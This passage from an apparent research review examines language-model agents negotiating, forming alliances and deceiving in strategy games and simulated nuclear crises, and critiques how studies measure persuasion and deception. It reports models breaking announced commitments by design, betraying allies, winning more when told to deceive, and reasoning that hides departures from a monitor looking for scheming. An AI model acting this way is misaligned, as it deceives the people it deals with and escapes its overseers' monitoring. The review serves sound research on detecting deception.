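The researchers had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, label each message with whichever of eight tactics it contained. A message could have several labels. They chose this model and its instructions by comparing three small models' labels for 128 messages with those of three experts who had co-written the study. Agreement among the experts averaged 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models agreed moderately well with the experts, and better than paid crowd workers did. The models recognised apologies and compliments reliably but had trouble with personal thoughts.

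Li and colleagues then compared how much a player used each tactic with how many supply centres the player gained or lost that year. The table shows the simple correlation and the result of a second analysis that controlled for the other tactics and how much the player wrote. A positive figure means players who used the tactic more tended to gain more centres.

| Tactic | What the message does | Simple correlation | Coefficient in the second analysis |
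|---|---|---|---|
| Game move | Discusses plans for a move | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Rapport | Builds trust and mutual understanding | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Sharing information | Reports on other players | 0.18 | −0.15 |
| Reasoning | Justifies or speculates about moves | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Apology | Expresses regret about past moves | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Compliment | Praises the recipient | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Reassurance | Supports the recipient's confidence | 0.15 | −0.25 |
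| Personal thoughts | Reveals opinions or feelings | 0.13 | −0.05 |

All eight tactics have positive simple correlations with success, largely because successful players wrote more of everything. In the second analysis, four tactics have a negative association with success and two have almost no effect. Discussing moves and building rapport remain positive.

Li and colleagues grouped the tactics by Aristotle's three kinds of appeal: credibility, logic and emotion. They concluded that credibility and logic worked best and that players distrusted emotional appeals. Their figures do not support this. Reasoning, the only logic tactic, has a negative coefficient, and rapport, which they class as emotional, has the second-highest positive one.

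The relationships are also modest. Even the strongest simple correlation, 0.24, accounts for only about 6% of the variation in centres gained. Programs trained on the tactics and length of the messages were right about 61% of the time when predicting whether a player would gain centres, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Why correlation with winning is not enough

A tactic can correlate with success without causing it. For example, a player whose neighbours want to cooperate may send more messages about joint moves because it has more of them to discuss, and may take more centres because its neighbours support it.

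Li and colleagues added up messages and centres over a whole game year, so some gains may have come before the messages. A player who attacks a neighbour in spring and apologises before autumn may finish the year with an extra centre and an apology on record, but the attack would be the cause of both. Players may also reassure an ally mostly when the alliance is in trouble, in which case reassurance would be associated with losses even if it helped.

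Li and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing eventual winners with losers who then held the same number of centres. Among players with five centres, winners negotiated more than losers, with adjusted yearly counts of 20.0 and 12.5. The difference was statistically significant for players with four to eight centres. But two players with five centres can be in very different positions if one has two reliable allies and the other faces three attackers. Winners may also be keener players who both write more and plan more carefully.

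Duffy and colleagues told the persuader which tactic to use, which avoids most of these problems. Apologies did relatively well in their experiment, but in the human games they had no clear relationship with gains after the adjustment. The two findings are compatible, because an apology could improve Mistral-Small's rating of Turkey and still win no territory from experienced human players.

### How models' messages differ from people's

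Li and colleagues also gave three models the positions, recent orders and conversations from 1,000 negotiation phases in the human games and had them write the next reply. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, a version of Llama 8B trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and the 24-billion-parameter Magistral.

Magistral's mix of tactics was closest to that of the human players. The R1-trained model differed from them most, especially in how it discussed moves and shared information about others. Its replies often affirmed the alliance without proposing an order. All three models had trouble matching how people shared personal thoughts and offered reassurance. People also joked, hedged and admitted that a plan helped only themselves, which the models seldom did.

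Further training on 18,420 human messages brought the models somewhat closer to the human mix. Li and colleagues took these messages from phases in which the player gained centres, but the messages may not have caused the gains. The researchers did not test the retrained models in complete games, so it is unknown whether writing more like a successful person helps a model win. The three models are small, so the results may not apply to the larger models in other Diplomacy experiments.

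### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

Payne studied coercion by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 two-player games. On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next action. It then announced an intended action and chose a real one, which could be different. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program assigned each action a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions.

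Payne counted words and actions as matching if their values were within 50 points of each other.

| Model | Action matched the announcement | Action was more aggressive | Action was less aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

The 50-point rule is much stricter for nuclear actions than for conventional ones. A formal diplomatic protest is worth 3 points and a border incursion 50, so announcing the first and ordering the second counts as a match. Limited nuclear use and the next step up are 125 points apart, so even a one-step difference there counts as a mismatch. Payne reports that Claude matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels and usually exceeded them at higher levels, which he interprets as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. The uneven scale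 probably accounts for part of this pattern.

Accidents also complicate the figures, because the program sometimes replaced a nuclear action with a more extreme one. In one game, GPT-5.2 announced and chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, but an accident turned it into all-out nuclear war. Payne presents this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for not following through, although it had chosen the action it announced.

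The models also made conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"). Payne counted 285 of them, 241 from GPT-5.2. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of the threats and maintained or raised their level of force after the rest. They also de-escalated after 25% of nuclear-level actions in general. Some opponents would have de-escalated without a threat, so the 27% does not measure how often threats worked.

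No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. When a model de-escalated, it only fought less hard. The rules help explain this, because the side with the more aggressive action each turn generally gained territory from the other, and a large enough lead won the game. Backing down therefore usually meant losing territory, and a threat had to be severe enough to outweigh that loss.

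The timing of the announcements weakened them further. Each side saw the other's announcement only after both had acted, so it could not influence the opponent's action on that turn. It could affect later turns by building a reputation, but a reputation for honesty did not always help. GPT-5.2's actions matched its announcements most often, yet it lost all four of its games against the other models when there was no deadline. Payne attributes these losses to opponents believing its signals of restraint and taking advantage of them. With a deadline, GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive and won six of eight games.

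### Comparing moves with and without the message

Li and colleagues give an example of successful persuasion from a game between human players. Turkey admits to having betrayed Russia earlier, argues that it is the only power with a reason to offer a fair alliance, and suggests attacks on Moscow and Warsaw. Russia orders both attacks, and Turkey supports the one on Moscow.

The orders fit the message, but they don't show that the message caused them. Moscow and Warsaw are Russian home centres, so Russia had good reason to attack them anyway. Wongkamjan and colleagues, who studied Cicero, had a better measure because they recorded players' plans before each round of talks. Even so, a player may change its plans because it heard from someone else or reconsidered.

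Researchers can replay a language model's decision with and without the message. Lorè and colleagues did this in their repeated two-player games and added a third version with meaningless text. For Qwen, the partner's latest message reduced the expected rate of switching moves by about 12.9 percentage points, and the meaningless text reduced it by about 7.4. More than half of the effect therefore did not depend on what the partner had said. For Falcon, the meaningless text reduced switching slightly more than the real message did (4.8 points against 4.4).

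Duffy and colleagues' program could run a similar test in Diplomacy. In the Serbia example, a researcher would save the position just before Austria writes its orders, then replay it many times with Turkey's warning about Budapest, with an irrelevant message of the same length, and with no message. The researcher would then compare how often the army leaves Serbia in each version. If the warning raised that share from 30% to 50%, about 93 replays of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Duffy and colleagues say that an experiment with 120 replays can cost less than $10.

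Further versions could separate persuasion from threats and bargaining. Turkey might send the warning alone, with a threat, or with an offer of support into Rumania. If Austria leaves Serbia only when the message includes the offer, Turkey has bargained with Austria rather than persuaded it.

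## How alliances form, hold and break

When a game has three or more players, an alliance depends on what each member could get from other players as well as on what the partners promise each other. In Diplomacy, for example, Turkey can offer Austria support, but Russia can make Austria a better offer, and Turkey can then seek an alliance with Russia instead.

### Any two of three players can divide 100

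The three-player majority game is the simplest version of this problem. Any two players can divide 100 points between them, and a player without a partner gets nothing.

Suppose Players 1 and 2 agree on 50 each. Player 3 then tries to win one of them over:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Players 1 and 2 agree to share equally** | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| **Player 3 offers Player 1 60 points** | 60 | 0 | 40 |
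| **Player 2 offers Player 3 50 points** | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| **Player 1 offers Player 3 60 points** | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| **Player 2 offers Player 1 50 points** | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Both members of each new pair gain by switching, yet four switches bring everyone back to the first deal.

No division of the 100 points would stop the cycle. Two players have no reason to break away only if they already have at least 100 points between them, and this must be true of all three pairs. The three pairs' totals must therefore add up to at least 300. That sum counts each player's share twice, so the players would need at least 150 points in all, which is more than the 100 they have.

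In game theory, the core is the set of outcomes that no group could improve on by acting alone. The majority game has an empty core. *Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core* describes games with an empty core as inherently unstable, because some group wants to pull out whatever the outcome.

The same paper gives an example in which the players cannot divide their gains freely. Player X gets 2 with Y and 1 with Z, Y gets 2 with Z and 1 with X, and Z gets 2 with X and 1 with Y. Whichever pair forms, one of its members would rather be with the third player, who would welcome the change. Diplomacy can produce similar situations, since two allies who capture three supply centres have to divide them two and one.

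The core of the majority game is empty because the three players together have too little to share. If a three-way agreement were worth 150 points, giving each player 50 would satisfy every pair. *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set* (2008) has an example where the core is empty by a small margin, with claims that add up to 45 when only 42 is available. A game's designer can therefore make alliances more or less stable by changing how much all the players can earn together.

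Talk helps a player find a partner and agree on a division, but it can't make the agreement stable, because the player left out can use the same channel to make a better offer. The bidding stops only when the players run out of time or something binds them to a deal. In Diplomacy, where negotiation ends before the players write their orders, a late offer has an advantage because the player it excludes may have no time to answer it.

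Players who expect to meet again have another reason to keep a deal. In *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019), three players repeatedly divide a dollar, and one of them has a veto. In a single round, the veto player takes everything. Over repeated rounds, the players can keep equal shares if they all expect the veto player to take everything once anyone departs from them. Even if the veto player offered another player the whole dollar to break the pattern, that player would gain 67 cents once and lose 33 cents in every later round. The arrangement fails if the veto player can make secret side payments.

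People also don't always leave the third player out. *Equitable Distribution in a Three Players Problem* (Szopa, 2014) reports an experiment on a game with an empty core in which three-way results were still the most probable.

### Signalling an alliance

Coalition signalling means showing, by message or move, a willingness to act jointly with a particular player. A sample prompt for the conquest game C2C contains an example. On the first turn, Commander Green privately writes to Commander Yellow with concerns about Red's position in the northeast, and Yellow agrees. Green then places two armies on one of Yellow's territories.

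Signals of this kind differ in what they commit the sender to and who is meant to notice them:

- **An invitation** proposes joint action, as in "Shall we deal with Red together?" It commits the sender to nothing, and the sender can make the same proposal to everyone.
- **A pledge** names something the sender will do, such as staying out of a territory for two turns. The receiver can later check it against the sender's moves.
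- **A declaration meant for outsiders** tells other players that the alliance exists, for example "Yellow and I will answer any attack on either of us." It may deter an attack, but it may also give the outsiders a reason to unite.
- **A costly favour** is a move that helps the partner at the sender's expense, such as supporting a partner's attack in Diplomacy.

Giving armies to Yellow is a smaller sacrifice for Green than it appears. Each player in C2C receives two support armies per turn, cannot place them on its own territory and loses them if it does not use them. Green therefore gives up nothing it could have used for its own defence, and the only drawback is that it strengthens a rival. The choice of Yellow is still informative, because Green could have helped Blue instead.

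The gift also can't publicly declare an alliance, because players in C2C see only the actions that they take or that target them. The others could at most notice that Yellow has more troops on a territory next to theirs. In Diplomacy, everyone sees support orders once the players reveal their moves, so outsiders learn about the alliance too.

### The alliance dilemma

Even if no rival makes a better offer, a partner may accept help and give none in return. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, call this an alliance dilemma. To find one, they hold all other players' behaviour fixed and look at the choices of two possible allies. Let *R* be what each earns if both cooperate and *P* what each earns if neither does. If only one cooperates, it earns *S* and the other earns *T*.

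The two players face a dilemma if *R* is greater than both *P* and *S*, and at least one of two temptations exists. The first, which Hughes and colleagues call greed, exists when *T* is greater than *R*, so that a player gains by cheating a cooperative partner. The second, which they call fear, exists when *P* is greater than *S*, so that a player who expects to be cheated does better by not cooperating.

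In the game Odd One Out, three players each choose one of two actions, A or B. A player whose choice differs from the other two wins the whole prize, and if all three match, they split it equally. Suppose Player 3 always chooses A. Players 1 and 2 can each get a third of the prize by also choosing A. But either could win everything by being the only one to choose B, and if both try it, Player 3 wins everything. Simple learning programs playing as Players 1 and 2 drifted towards B and ended up with nothing.

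Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random three-player games with two actions and found an alliance dilemma in 54% of them. All the games came from one simple family, so the figure is not an estimate of how common the dilemma is in auctions or board games.

They then tested more capable learning programs in a game called Gifting. Three players start with five chips each, and on every turn a player must give one of its chips to another player or throw it away. After 15 turns, the player with the most chips wins a prize of 1, and players who tie for first share it. If everyone throws chips away, all three tie and receive 1/3 each. If two players exchange chips, they receive 1/2 each and the third player gets nothing. But a player who receives chips without returning any can win the whole prize.

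When all the players were learning programs, they learned to throw all their chips away. When the researchers replaced one of them with a simple program that copied whatever Player 1 did, Player 1 learned to give it chips and the two shared the prize. The learning program could therefore join an alliance with a partner that reliably reciprocated, but it could not establish one with partners that were also still learning.

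Hughes and colleagues next let the programs sign contracts. On each step, a player could name a partner, an action it promised to take and an action it wanted from that partner. If two offers matched, the contract bound both players and the game blocked every other action, so neither could cheat the other. Two programs with access to contracts learned to exchange chips and shut out a third that could not sign any.

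In another version, players had six steps to keep a promise and paid a fine of 1, as much as the whole prize, if they failed. This version was harder to learn. Early in training, the programs played almost at random and broke most of their contracts, which taught them not to sign. To prevent this, the researchers made them offer contracts some of the time during training. The programs first signed agreements not to give each other chips, and only later signed agreements to exchange them. They also gave fewer chips than under binding contracts, probably because partners still sometimes broke their agreements.

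Contracts made partners reliable but didn't determine which player would be left out. In Gifting, as in the majority game, any two players can take the prize from the third. When all three programs could sign contracts, they still outbid one another for partners, but now did so before signing, and their rewards during training became erratic.

These programs started with no concept of a promise. Language models have learned about promises and reputations from human text, so they may be able to form alliances without enforcement, a possibility that C2C tests.

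### Hedonic games and stable groups

For more than three agents, economists use hedonic games to study how they all divide into groups and whether any of them then wants to move. In these games, each player cares only about who is in its own group. A division is Nash-stable if no player would rather join another group or be alone. Unlike the core, Nash stability concerns only moves by one player at a time. These moves count even if the other group would reject the newcomer.

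In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) apply this theory to language models that form teams to answer questions. Every agent has a score between 0 and 1 for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. They value a team of *k* agents by taking the highest score any member has in each subject, averaging the three and subtracting a coordination penalty of 0.15 × *k*^1.3. The members split this value equally.

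Their first theorem gives conditions under which a Nash-stable division exists and a program can find it efficiently. In the proof, agents move one at a time to teams they prefer. If every such move also raises the combined value of all the teams, no division can occur twice. The number of possible divisions is finite, so the moves must eventually stop, and at that point no agent wants to switch teams.

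The proof depends on the assumption that any move that benefits the agent making it also benefits the agents as a whole. This rules out the cycle in the majority game, where the total is always 100, so changing partners cannot raise it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover contests in which one alliance gains only what another player loses.

The agents must also judge teams accurately. Guo and colleagues put the smallest difference between the values of two unequal teams at 0.08, so the theorem requires agents to reliably recognise differences of 0.04. The models did so only for differences above 0.14 to 0.22. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second result, which depends on how consistently an agent repeats its answer when asked again.

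Their experiment has five difficult decisions, each with a consistency of 0.86, and ten easy ones, each with a consistency of 0.98. They put the chance that consistent agents reach a stable division at 0.90, so the probability of stability should be at least 0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90, or about 0.35. But they estimated the 0.90 from the same experiment. Their formula gives a minimum of 0.38 for this factor, which lowers the bound to about 0.14.

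The experiment used two agents each from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. In each round, every agent said whether it wanted to change teams, and the program moved one of those that did. The round-by-round process ended when nobody wanted to move or after 30 rounds. Guo and colleagues repeated it 400 times for each of six methods. These are the results for the three main ways of prompting the agents:

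| Instructions to the agents | Stable divisions | Consistency of preferences |
|---|---|---|
| **State a preference** | 41.8% | 0.64 |
| **Reason step by step first** | 58.4% | 0.74 |
| **Compare skills, gaps, value and coordination cost first** | 73.2% | 0.86 |

More consistent agents formed more stable teams, as the second theorem suggests. However, the researchers checked stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move, and their answers do not fit the formula for a team's value. Under that formula, the published skill scores would give the first GPT-4 agent about 0.57 alone and no more than 0.19 in a pair. The other five would also receive more alone than in a pair, so the only stable division would be six agents working alone. Yet the teams had 2.1 members on average. The 73.2% therefore measures how often the agents said they were content, whether or not a better place was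 available to them.

The assumed difference of 0.08 does not hold either. The first GPT-4 agent's values for pairing with the other GPT-4 agent and with the first Claude agent differ by only 0.003.

The agents reported their preferences to the program and never wrote to one another, so the experiment does not test whether talk makes alliances more stable. Lorè and colleagues found that small models changed their moves less often when they could exchange messages, which suggests it would be worth adding chat to this experiment.

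### Finding alliances in a conversation

*Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions* (Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) represents alliances in Diplomacy as a network. Each link is an agreement between two players about the orders for particular units, and a coalition consists of the agreements that the players honour. The paper uses a network because a hedonic game puts each player in exactly one group, whereas in Diplomacy Italy can agree with Austria about one fleet and with France about an army on the same turn.

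They looked for these agreements in 140 games that people played on webDiplomacy. GPT-4o first listed the places that two players mentioned to each other. A smaller model from Cicero then predicted each unit's next order twice, once without the conversation and once with it. If Italy and Austria discuss the Eastern Mediterranean, and the model, given their conversation, predicts that Italy's fleet in the Ionian Sea will go there, the two have probably agreed on that move. A simple classifier made the final decision.

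To train and test this method, Kulkarni and colleagues labelled five games by hand. They counted each combination of one unit, one pair of players and one turn as a case, and found an agreement in only 2.6% of cases.

| Method | Reported agreements that were real | Real agreements that it found |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o alone** | 26% | 47% |
| **Cicero's predictions alone** | 43% | 45% |
| **Both together** | 63% | 48% |

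The combined method raised far fewer false alarms, but it still missed about half of the agreements. Players often imply a deal or change it several times before the turn ends, which makes it hard to tell what they finally agreed to.

Across the larger dataset, the combined method reported 11,008 agreements, and players made the agreed move in 8,344 of them, or 76%. This is a rough guide to how often people keep their word. If the method mistakes a player's existing plan for an agreement, the player will seem to have kept a promise they never made. The method may also miss vague promises, which could be easier to break.

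The second half of the study estimates which agreements players will honour. For each player, the researchers multiplied the value of the position the agreement would produce by the chance that the partner would keep its side. They then multiplied the two players' results to score the agreement. An agreement scores highly only if it is good for both players and each has reason to trust the other.

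The score ranked the agreed orders first among possible orders for the same units in 74% of the agreements that players honoured and 26% of those they broke. Cicero's estimate of the position's value did not distinguish honoured agreements from broken ones, with average ranking scores of 0.36 and 0.37. A good position was therefore a poor sign that an alliance would hold unless the partner also seemed likely to cooperate.

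### Alliances in Cooperate to Compete

C2C is the fullest test of alliances among recent language-model agents. O'Neill and colleagues designed its map so that players would need each other for a while. Ten of the 12 territories are divided among four regions (northwest, northeast, southwest and southeast). The other two are chokepoints that control diagonal movement.

Each player's secret objective is to control two diagonally opposite regions. There are only two such pairs, so at least two of the four players must have the same objective. Players who share an objective are direct rivals, while players with different objectives need none of the same regions. An agent therefore has good reason to find out another player's objective, but it can't check what that player tells it.

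A player starts its turn by adding two armies to one of its territories, plus two for each region it fully controls. It can then attack neighbouring territories as often as it likes, except on its first turn. Dice decide the result, and the defender wins ties. In the same turn, the player can open one private conversation of up to eight messages and give away its two support armies. As in So Long Sucker, only one player can win, so no alliance is sure to last until the end.

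One game shows how quickly alliances can change. On turn 3, Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, and it later allied with both Blue and Green. On turn 6, Yellow persuaded Blue to attack Green. Blue then betrayed Yellow, which pretended to forgive it. By turn 14 the two were allies again and Yellow was using Blue's support. On turn 17, Yellow betrayed Blue and won.

The agents ran on six models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 Mini, and Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning. O'Neill and colleagues first had 40 students and staff at their university play 82 games, each against three agents. The players did not know which models they faced. The researchers then replayed the 82 starting positions with an agent in the human's seat. These agents, which they call reference agents, ran on models chosen at random from the six.

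### Changing how one agent negotiates

O'Neill and colleagues extended the set to 162 starting positions and changed the behaviour of one agent in each game. In one version, the agent could not start or receive conversations. In the other four, it got a short piece of strategic advice. The table gives the changed agent's win rate and its number of wins, calculated from the percentages. The p-values compare each version with the reference agents.

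| Version | Games won | Wins out of 162 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference agents** | 22.2% | 36 | – |
| **No negotiation** | 12.3% | 20 | 0.013 |
| **Single partner** | 16.7% | 27 | 0.10 |
| **Aggressive bargaining** | 30.9% | 50 | 0.024 |
| **Support seeking** | 30.9% | 50 | 0.041 |
| **Deception** | 32.7% | 53 | 0.017 |

The version without negotiation provides a comparison that the Diplomacy and So Long Sucker experiments lack. Only the tested agent was silent. The other three players still held 1,777 conversations in these games, compared with 2,427 among all four players in the reference games. The drop to 12.3% therefore measures the effect of silencing one player while the others negotiate. Part of that effect may come from the other three agreeing to attack the silent player. The result does not show what would happen if all four were silent.

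The agent with a single partner followed instructions to choose an ally at the start and negotiate with it every turn, whatever happened. It kept 77.0% of its agreements, up from 70.6%. It also made 0.54 promises of support per deal, up from 0.36, but the number it received rose only slightly, from 0.29 to 0.31. This is consistent with the majority game, since a partner has little reason to offer more to a player that will never leave. The agent also won less often, but the drop is small enough that it could be due to chance.

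The other three versions all won more often. The agent told to bargain aggressively asked for deals that favoured it. It accepted a first offer in 51.5% of its deals, down from 68.5%, but still reached agreement in about 95% of its negotiations. The support-seeking agent almost doubled the support promises it received, from 0.29 to 0.56 per deal. The third agent, told to deceive when necessary, won three more games than the other two, far too few to show that deception works better than hard bargaining.

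None of the five results is conclusive on its own, because the lowest p-value is 0.013 and a common correction for five comparisons requires one below 0.01. The comparisons also share one set of reference games. If the reference agents were unlucky in those games, all three improvements would look larger than they are, and the harm from silence would look smaller.

The researchers did not test an agent given extra advice unrelated to strategy, so the longer prompts alone might have affected play. Prompt length is unlikely to explain the improvements, though, because the single-partner agent also received extra advice and won less often. A more serious limitation is that the modified agents played only against ordinary reference agents, which accept most offers, and never against people. Their advantage would probably shrink if all players bargained aggressively.

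### People and models as partners

On the original 82 starting positions, people won almost twice as often as the reference agents and about as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, which the researchers tested separately.

| | People | Reference agents | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Games won** | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| **Negotiations that led to a deal** | 73.5% or 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
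| **Agreements per deal** | 1.52 | 2.25 | 1.97 |
| **Support promises given per deal** | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| **Support promises received per deal** | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| **Follow-through rate** | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| **Opponents approached per game** | 1.94 | 1.60 | 1.88 |

The paper gives two figures for how often people closed a deal: 73.5% in the introduction and the detailed results in the appendix, and 83.5% in the main discussion of the results. The lower figure is more likely to be correct because it appears twice, once with a margin of error. Either way, people walked away from negotiations much more often than the models did.

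People also made simpler deals and rarely offered support, but they received more than five promises of support for each one they gave. Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as many games as people did, even though it promised about eight times as much support per deal.

Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was a significantly more reliable partner than people, although the abstract makes this claim about language-model agents in general. Gemini's follow-through rate, the share of its agreements that its later moves honoured, was 12 percentage points higher than people's (p = 0.00062). The reference agents' rate differed from people's by about 5 points (p = 0.43), and the paper's discussion calls the two rates similar.

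Even the difference from Gemini may not be purely one of honesty. A promise of support requires a player to give something away, while a promise not to attack only requires it to refrain from a move. People and models made different mixes of promises, so their follow-through rates could differ even if they were equally willing to keep each kind. Comparing the rates separately for each kind of promise would settle this.

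People and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more alike in how they chose partners. Both approached more opponents than the reference agents did, Gemini despite its games lasting about five rounds on average instead of eight. Both also had more overlap between the players they negotiated with and those they attacked, although one figure caption in the paper gives the opposite result for people. O'Neill and colleagues interpret the overlap as a readiness to switch between treating a player as a partner and as a target.

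Their measure of overlap is crude, however. It runs from 0, when a player talks to each opponent as often as it attacks them, to 1, when it never attacks anyone it talks to. People scored 0.845, Gemini 0.838 and the reference agents 0.930. But a player that attacks one opponent ten times and talks to them once would score 0.9, even though it treats that opponent as both partner and target. The order of events would be more informative, because it would distinguish a player that makes peace after attacking from one that betrays a partner.

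## Deception in messages and how it is measured

When a C2C player attacks a partner, the game log records the attack but not whether the attacker intended to keep the agreement when making it. The log alone therefore doesn't show which broken agreements were deceptive.

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. It counts as deception only if somebody believes it, since deceiving means getting another player to hold a belief that one takes to be false. Several other things are easy to confuse with deception:

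- **Error.** An agent that misreads the map may report an army that isn't there. The report is false, but the agent isn't trying to mislead anyone.
- **A bluff made by a move.** An offer of zero-value cards in Cattle Trade can fool an opponent without asserting anything. *Lies We Can See* (2026) studies agents in a 3D version of the game Among Us, where they can mislead by what they do as well as by what they say.
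- **A promise honestly made and later broken.** The promise was deceptive only if the player already intended to break it. This is hard to establish even for Gemini's "alliance bank".
- **A misleading truth, or silence.** Either can deceive without a lie, as Turkey's true warning about Budapest could.
- **Indifference to the truth.** An agent may accuse Blue because it has to accuse somebody, with no view on whether Blue is guilty. Philosophers call this bullshit. The agent doesn't take its claim to be false, so this falls outside the definition, but it can do the same damage.

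*Lying to Win* defines deception as systematically giving false information to satisfy external incentives. This definition is easier to test because it doesn't depend on a model's beliefs, which nobody can observe directly, but it leaves out true statements that mislead.

### A constructed example

The following invented game uses the rules of Among Us, in which a hidden Impostor kills the other players, called Crewmates, while they try to identify it and vote it out.

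1. Blue passes through Electrical and goes on to the Cafeteria. Red, the Impostor, doesn't see this.
2. Red kills Yellow in Electrical and walks to Storage, where it meets Green.
3. Green later finds the body and calls a meeting. Red writes in its private reasoning that Blue must have been in Medbay all along, but that it will place Blue in Electrical.
4. Red tells the meeting: "Green and I were in Storage together. Blue was in Electrical earlier."
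5. Green believes this and announces: "I'll vote for Blue."
6. Blue explains that it left before Yellow arrived. Green changes its mind and abstains.

Red's claim about Blue is a lie if lying means saying what one believes to be false, but not if the statement must also be false, because Blue really was in Electrical. The table compares three messages with three kinds of evidence.

| Message | Private reasoning | Game record | Next move |
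|---|---|---|---|
| **Red:** "Green and I were in Storage together." | Consistent | True | Nothing to compare |
| **Red:** "Blue was in Electrical earlier." | Contradicts it | True | Nothing to compare |
| **Green:** "I'll vote for Blue." | Consistent | Nothing to compare | Contradicts it |

None of the three comparisons flags Red's alibi, which is true but misleading. The only broken promise belongs to Green, who was honest.

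### Comparing messages with private reasoning

Shi (2026), in *The Structure of Deception*, had groups of five language-model agents play six economic games for ten rounds each. A round had three stages:

1. Each agent privately stated what it planned to do and what it planned to announce.
2. The agents announced their intended actions one after another, each seeing the earlier announcements.
3. Each agent chose its action.

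An agent broke its word if its action differed from its announcement. Shi called this premeditated if the announcement also differed from the agent's private plan, and impulsive if the announcement matched the plan.

The comparison distinguishes premeditated breaches from unpremeditated ones, which look alike from outside. In the Diner's Dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order an expensive meal. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in this game, and nearly all of these breaches were premeditated. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where somebody must accept a loss to spare everyone a larger one, it broke 29.2%, but only 4.5% of those breaches were premeditated. Shi's explanation is that GPT-5.2 announced that it would volunteer, then saw that others had also volunteered and it wasn't needed.

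An agent's private reasoning may not reflect what drives its choice. Even when the reasoning influences a decision, as in Fish and colleagues' pricing experiment, it may omit the real reason. The instructions can also shape the reasoning. For example, asking an agent for both a planned action and a planned announcement may suggest that the two could differ.

In a separate experiment with nine models and single-round games, Shi found that models departed from an announced action in 56.6% of cases. A judge model read the reasoning behind 20,428 of these departures. The reasoning didn't mention the announcement in 83.3% of GPT-5 mini's departures, compared with 18.6% of Qwen3 235B's. A monitor that looked for scheming in the reasoning would have found nothing in the cases where the announcement wasn't mentioned. But Shi had assigned the announcements instead of letting the models write them,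 so the models may have ignored them because they hadn't made the promises themselves.

Human players leave no such text, so Wongkamjan and colleagues asked them to mark their own lies, which works only if they are honest with the researchers. With language models, researchers can also look at internal activity. *Lies We Can See* reports that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used this method to detect deception in Among Us. Such a detector needs labelled examples, so someone still has to decide what counts as deception.

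### Comparing promises with moves

O'Neill and colleagues calculated a follow-through rate for C2C by comparing each promise with the player's later moves. This method doesn't require access to anyone's thoughts, so it works for both people and models. It can't distinguish a change of mind from a plan to cheat, and it doesn't measure false claims that contain no promise.

A broken promise also does not show that anyone was fooled. In Shi's Diner's Dilemma games, the GPT-5.2 agents saw each other break nearly every announcement and rated their trust in one another at about 1 on a 1-to-5 scale. Their announcements could have misled almost no one after the first round or two, even though the measured deception rate stayed above 90%.

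The rate also combines harmful and harmless breaches. In the single-round games, models broke their assigned promises 72.9% of the time on average when they could gain without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when the gain came at the group's expense.

### Checking claims against the game

A program can compare a factual claim in a message with the game's records. The researcher must first decide whether to use the records of what was true in the game or of what the speaker had seen.

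Shi measured deception by comparing messages with what the speaker had seen. Four agents running on GPT-5.4 explored a small world, gathered food and water for a shared settlement, and could send messages if they chose. The program labelled a message a fabrication if the agent reported on a region it had never visited, and an omission if the agent had seen something but claimed that nothing notable had happened. Calling five or more units of food "some" counted as a distortion.

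This method detects fabricated claims that happen to be true, such as Red's claim about Blue. But it also labels an agent's accurate report of a teammate's discovery as a fabrication. Checking claims against the true state of the game instead would clear that agent, but it would also clear Red. Neither method detects an alibi that is true but misleading.

Some games leave no record against which to check a player's statements. In Twenty Questions, for example, the answering player thinks of an object and may never write it down. *Lying to Win* handles this by copying the conversation at the point where the questioner identifies the object and comparing the model's answers across the copies. If those answers can't all be true, at least one is false, whatever the object was.

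### Asking a judge to label messages

A human or another language model can act as a judge, reading each message and labelling it. Unlike a simple program, a judge can recognise a vague answer or a misleading hint. Its verdict depends on what it is allowed to read and which labels it can choose from. In the constructed example, a judge has reason to doubt Red's alibi if it knows about the murder, but not if it sees only the meeting.

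*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a careful method for measuring deception in Among Us. A judge with access to what the speaker knew labels each public statement twice, and the researchers keep only statements whose two labels agree. They record the speaker's role separately, so they don't assume that everything an Impostor says is false. They also exclude statements that mislead without a false assertion, which makes the remaining labels more reliable but means the dataset can't show how often agents mislead with true statements.

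Agreement between a judge's repeated labels shows only that the judge is consistent. To find out whether the labels are right, researchers need to compare them with human labels, and people often disagree about what a player meant.

### Strategic silence

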